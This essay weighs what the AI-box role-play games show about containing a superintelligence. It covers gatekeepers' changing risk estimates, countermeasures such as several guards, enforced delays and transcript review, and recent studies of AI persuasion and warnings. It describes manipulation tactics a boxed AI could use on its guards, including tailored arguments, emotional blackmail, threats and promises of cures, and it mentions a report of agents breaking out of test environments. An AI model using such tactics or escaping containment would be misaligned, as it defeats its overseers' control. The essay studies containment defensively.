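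In 2015, a LessWrong member who was leaving the site, partly because they thought its readers relied too much on thought experiments, asked what the game tests besides "the ability of two humans to outwit each other". A defender replied that the game was a response to one specific claim, that a superintelligence is easy to box because no amount of social skill could persuade a guard to release it. A single win is a counterexample to that claim. The defender regarded other reasons for trusting boxes as a change of subject.

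Another critic answered that an experiment would be worthless if a coin flip decided whether the AI escaped, whatever one believed about boxing. This critic's main complaint was that the gatekeeper has to stay engaged. This lets an AI player win in ways that a real boxed AI wouldn't, either by being so abusive that the gatekeeper wants to leave or by piling up arguments that nobody could analyse without time or outside help.

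The defender is right that the coin flip is a poor comparison, because the gatekeeper in a game does make a decision under pressure from another person. But whether that decision resembles a real guard's is still relevant, because step 2 holds only if the superintelligence faces conditions at least roughly as favourable as the AI player's.

### Who has the advantage outside the game?

datawitch, who lost to Ra, thinks the game is much harder for the AI than reality would be. In the comments under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch points out that a gatekeeper has to hold out for two hours, while a real guard might do it as a full-time job. Ra knew datawitch well, but so would an AI that had read datawitch's old chats with friends.

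A real AI could also offer real benefits, whereas a human playing the AI can only pretend to have cured cancer. A boxed AI might produce a treatment that works, let doctors confirm it, and then explain that it needs an internet connection to develop the next one. If the gatekeeper refused, patients who needed that next treatment would die.

But several of Tuxedage's advantages came from the set-up, including his chance to research SoundLogic beforehand. A commenter objected that a boxed AI would be "superintelligent, not omniscient", and would know only what its captors chose to tell it. Someone else expected that a superintelligence's best techniques would hardly depend on differences between individuals. This fits datawitch's experience a little. When asked whether Ra had exploited a universal or at least common flaw, datawitch said yes, though this was one person's guess about everybody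 else, and expected to give in faster a second time.

A real guard also has no duty to answer quickly. One of datawitch's readers argued that it is almost always a mistake to accept a surprising conclusion just because you can't find the flaw in a long argument, and that you should take time and find out what other people think. The game prevents this, since the AI player can announce that the world's best scientists have checked the reasoning and found nothing wrong. datawitch replied that a gatekeeper doesn't have to be reasonable and can refuse even after conceding the argument. datawitch had planned to do this in the game, but the plan failed.

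Alexei's game is some evidence about how much the power to invent facts matters, because he had taken that power away from the AI player. By his own account he still came close to losing, so an AI player can put a gatekeeper under pressure without it. But Alexei won, and Tuxedage later decided that agreeing to remove the power had been a mistake.

The difference in danger is the hardest to assess. No gatekeeper has believed that typing "you are out" would release anything. One reader couldn't see how datawitch's surrender showed anything about someone who thought they were guarding a malign superintelligence. Another reader compared the game to prisons, where inmates can try to talk their way past staff every day but very rarely escape. A hospital worker disputed that escapes were so rare, recalling two alerts about prisoners who had slipped away from their escorts. The comparison is still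 useful because it suggests that ordinary people can resist ordinary persuaders for years when an institution supports them. It doesn't show how they would do against a much better persuader. Also, a prison officer, unlike a gatekeeper, usually can't free an inmate just by saying so.

Nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences. But the makers of a box could control many of the differences that favour the guard, such as how fast the AI can write and what it knows about the person reading.

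### What the gatekeepers came to believe

Tuxedage asked his gatekeepers before and after their games how likely an oracle AI would be to beat them. He also asked two of them how likely it would be to beat the average person.

| Gatekeeper | Result against Tuxedage | Oracle AI beats this gatekeeper | Oracle AI beats the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | gave in | 30% before, 99–100% after | 70% before, 99–100% after |
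| Alexei | held out | 99% before, over 99.9% after | not reported |
| Anonymous | held out | 50% before, over 80% after | 80% before, over 99% after |

All three players raised their estimates of the risk, even the two who won. These striking changes reflect how it felt to face a serious attempt at persuasion. They don't measure the risk, because none of the three had faced an oracle AI.

SoundLogic's jump to 99% is reasonable if he accepted step 2. Someone who has just lost to a human, and who thinks a superintelligence would be more persuasive than that human, should be nearly certain of losing to it under the same rules. But then his 99% follows from step 2 and can't be used as evidence for it. Tuxedage had asked him about "a similar experiment", so the answer concerns another text game, not a guarded building with procedures.

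After the game, SoundLogic also raised his estimate that someone would build human-level AI this century from 40% to 60%. He explained that he now understood better how Yudkowsky thinks, and so rated Yudkowsky's chances of success more highly. He may well understand Yudkowsky better, but a few hours of role-play is weak evidence for a twenty-point change in that forecast. The other two did not change their estimates.

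### Is one guard a fair test?

Many commenters thought the game tested a bad box. One of them went through Tuxedage's tactics and suggested a countermeasure for each:

- Against tailored arguments, use several guards who must all agree before anyone opens the box. Hide some of them from the AI, including one who only reads transcripts.
- Against speed, schedule breaks and make the guard wait before they can choose to release the AI.
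- Against lies, have outside readers search the transcripts, and destroy the AI if they catch it deceiving anyone. Separate copies of the AI, with no shared memory, could talk to different guards so that the readers can compare what they say.

Another commenter said that security-minded people would never call a box with a single guard competent, but did not blame Yudkowsky for testing one, since several people had proposed that kind of box.

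Most of the replies were based on the gap between humans and a superintelligence. One person compared adding guards to making a five-inch fence half an inch higher, because an AI that understands people as mechanisms would see a group as a few more copies of the same parts. Another thought the AI could threaten to punish every guard except the one who freed it. Someone else doubted that breaks would help, having accidentally made people feel rushed in conversations spread over several days.

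How much a group helps depends on whether its members would fail together. Suppose that each of three guards has a 10% chance of giving in and that all three must agree to release the AI. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the AI gets out 0.1% of the time. If one argument works on all of them or on none, the figure is still 10%. If any one guard can open the box alone, unrelated weaknesses raise the figure to about 27%. The plan to set guards against each other works best when one guard is enough, because when all must agree, a guard who has changed sides still has to win over the rest.

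There was a similar dispute over the separate copies. A critic expected each copy to work out what the others would say. The reply was that each copy would need a strategy that worked whatever had happened in the other conversations, and that worked on readers who had seen them all. That is surely harder than persuading one person in one sitting, though nobody can say whether it is hard enough to contain a superintelligence.

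Carl Shulman, who let Yudkowsky out in the first of the high-stakes games, said that the game "provides a bit of evidence" but doesn't show that boxing, especially in a broad sense, is useless. He expected such controls to work better on systems only modestly smarter than humans, and thought they took little enough effort to be worth having for a wider range of systems. His view seems the best reading of the games, because the fence comparison assumes an AI so capable that no precaution matters, and developers would presumably have to deal with weaker systems first.

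Another objection to safeguards was that people who know about them will stop taking a proof of friendliness seriously. A commenter raised it in reply to a proposal to prove an AI friendly and add precautions as well. That commenter wanted to treat the proof as if no precaution were possible, and to leave precautions out of most debates until somebody had the proof. A blunter critic compared the discussion to choosing a chain for a bear that you keep in the house to eat food waste. Defenders of precautions answered that people both drive carefully and wear seatbelts, and that some people would accept a nuclear power station without formal proofs for all its software.

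A box could plausibly make its owners complacent, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how much. The worry is a good reason not to oversell boxes but a weaker reason not to build them, because a developer might finish the AI before anyone finishes the proof.

There is also a limit to how strict a useful box can be, because people who want answers from an oracle AI have to read them. Yudkowsky described a harder game, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and the AI player can count on getting only one line in first. He thought he had a decent chance of winning against someone who believed in boxing, if the stakes were huge. Readers suggested defences, such as a script that destroys the AI as soon as it types anything. One of them pointed out that each improvement came closer to not having an unsafe AI with a guard at all.

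### What experiments on AI persuasion measure

Researchers can now test persuasive machines, which nobody could do when Tuxedage played. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments that bear directly on step 2. In the main ones, participants rated a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a later experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person, and the AI raised them by about 21p.

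So there is now evidence that a machine can out-persuade skilled humans in text. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words a reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

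This supports the commenter who wanted to slow the conversation down. It also resembles Tuxedage's "speed chess", though his barrage included emotional tactics and the AI's was mostly factual claims. But slowing the AI only brought it down to the level of a very good human persuader, and the games suggest that a good human persuader can sometimes win. A more capable AI might also be more persuasive in fifty words.

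The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again after a median of ten months. That might be reassuring if the guard has to wait before opening the box, though a follow-up after months can't show how much of the effect would fade overnight. Fading doesn't help if the guard can open the box at once, because the AI then needs to persuade the guard only briefly.

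Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to an oracle AI with a hidden agenda. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

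Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force people into an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion", since participants have volunteered their attention, and cites a campaign whose chatbots got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters they targeted. This is a good argument about elections, but it is less reassuring about boxing an AI. A guard whose job is to read the AI's output can't ignore it the way a voter can ignore a text message, so the guard is more like a participant in an experiment.

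In other ways the guard is much better placed to resist persuasion. A participant who warms to a housing policy breaks no promise and endangers nobody. A guard has one forbidden act to avoid, knows in advance what the AI may want, and would have to explain a release to colleagues. None of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to do something they had agreed not to do. Average effects are also the wrong measure of whether containment will hold. An AI that barely moves most people might still find the one guard who opens the box, and an AI that shifts everyone's opinion by ten points might never get anyone to break a firm rule.

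The British policy experiments also tested a different kind of influence from the one Tuxedage planned to use in his games. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI in the experiments had instructions to persuade by providing information. Tuxedage planned for emotional blackmail, pleading and tricks with several layers of reality, most of which the experiments leave out.

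### Does it help to warn people?

Every gatekeeper knows that the AI player wants to get out, so experiments that warn participants are a closer comparison. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions before the chat. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy issues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports a benefit from a short general warning, in two studies with a total of 3,208 people.

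*Just the Facts* (2026) looks less encouraging. Researchers told some participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and their belief in it still fell by 9.1 points on average. The drop wasn't detectably smaller than in the standard conversation, but the warning could have reduced it by up to about six points, so the result doesn't really contradict the others. Warnings probably help somewhat, but they clearly don't make people immune to persuasion.

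People may even resist an argument less when they know it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

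This seems to conflict with Tuxedage's advice that gatekeepers answer hard questions half-heartedly, because defending a position only traps them further. Both could be right, since a gatekeeper can lose the argument and still follow the rule, while somebody with a mild preference about exercise has no rule to fall back on once they stop arguing. It would be useful to test both approaches on people who have a rule to keep.

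A guard would also have to cope with lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead, but this depends on the model obeying, and a box is supposed to work even if the model doesn't. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is more useful for guards. Someone outside the conversation could read it and correct the guard, as long as the guard has to wait for the correction before deciding whether to let the AI out.

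### Guarding an AI that is already online

Several of datawitch's readers thought AI development had made the game outdated. One said the game's assumption that the makers of a dangerous AI would hesitate to connect it to anything seemed "a little silly in retrospect", since companies need to pay for their research. datawitch agreed that nobody really uses AI boxes, and noted in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* that OpenAI and Google gave their models internet access within months of launching them.

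Another reader answered that the human guard still exists in a different form. Before a company releases a model, people read its output and decide whether to approve it. This reader suspected that many employees of AI companies think nobody could persuade them to approve the wrong model, and thought they were overconfident. The games support the view that such confidence can be misplaced, since several confident gatekeepers lost.

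But approving a product is very different from deciding whether to release an AI that begs to be let out. The staff have test results, colleagues and a commercial reason to say yes. The model only has to look safe, and doesn't even have to mention its freedom. No AI-box game has tested whether people can resist this approach.

An AI may also escape without persuading anybody. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Even a guard with perfect willpower can't prevent an escape through a software flaw. The game can't represent this kind of escape because only a voluntary release counts as a win.

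One of datawitch's readers suggested borrowing from fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions inside boxes, divide large buildings into compartments, and leave gaps between buildings because they expect somebody to be careless. The reader would similarly put barriers around all the powerful computers an AI could escape to, and check regularly that each one is still running the software its owner installed. Such barriers could contain an AI whether it had talked its way past a guard or found a bug, provided it couldn't tamper with the checks.
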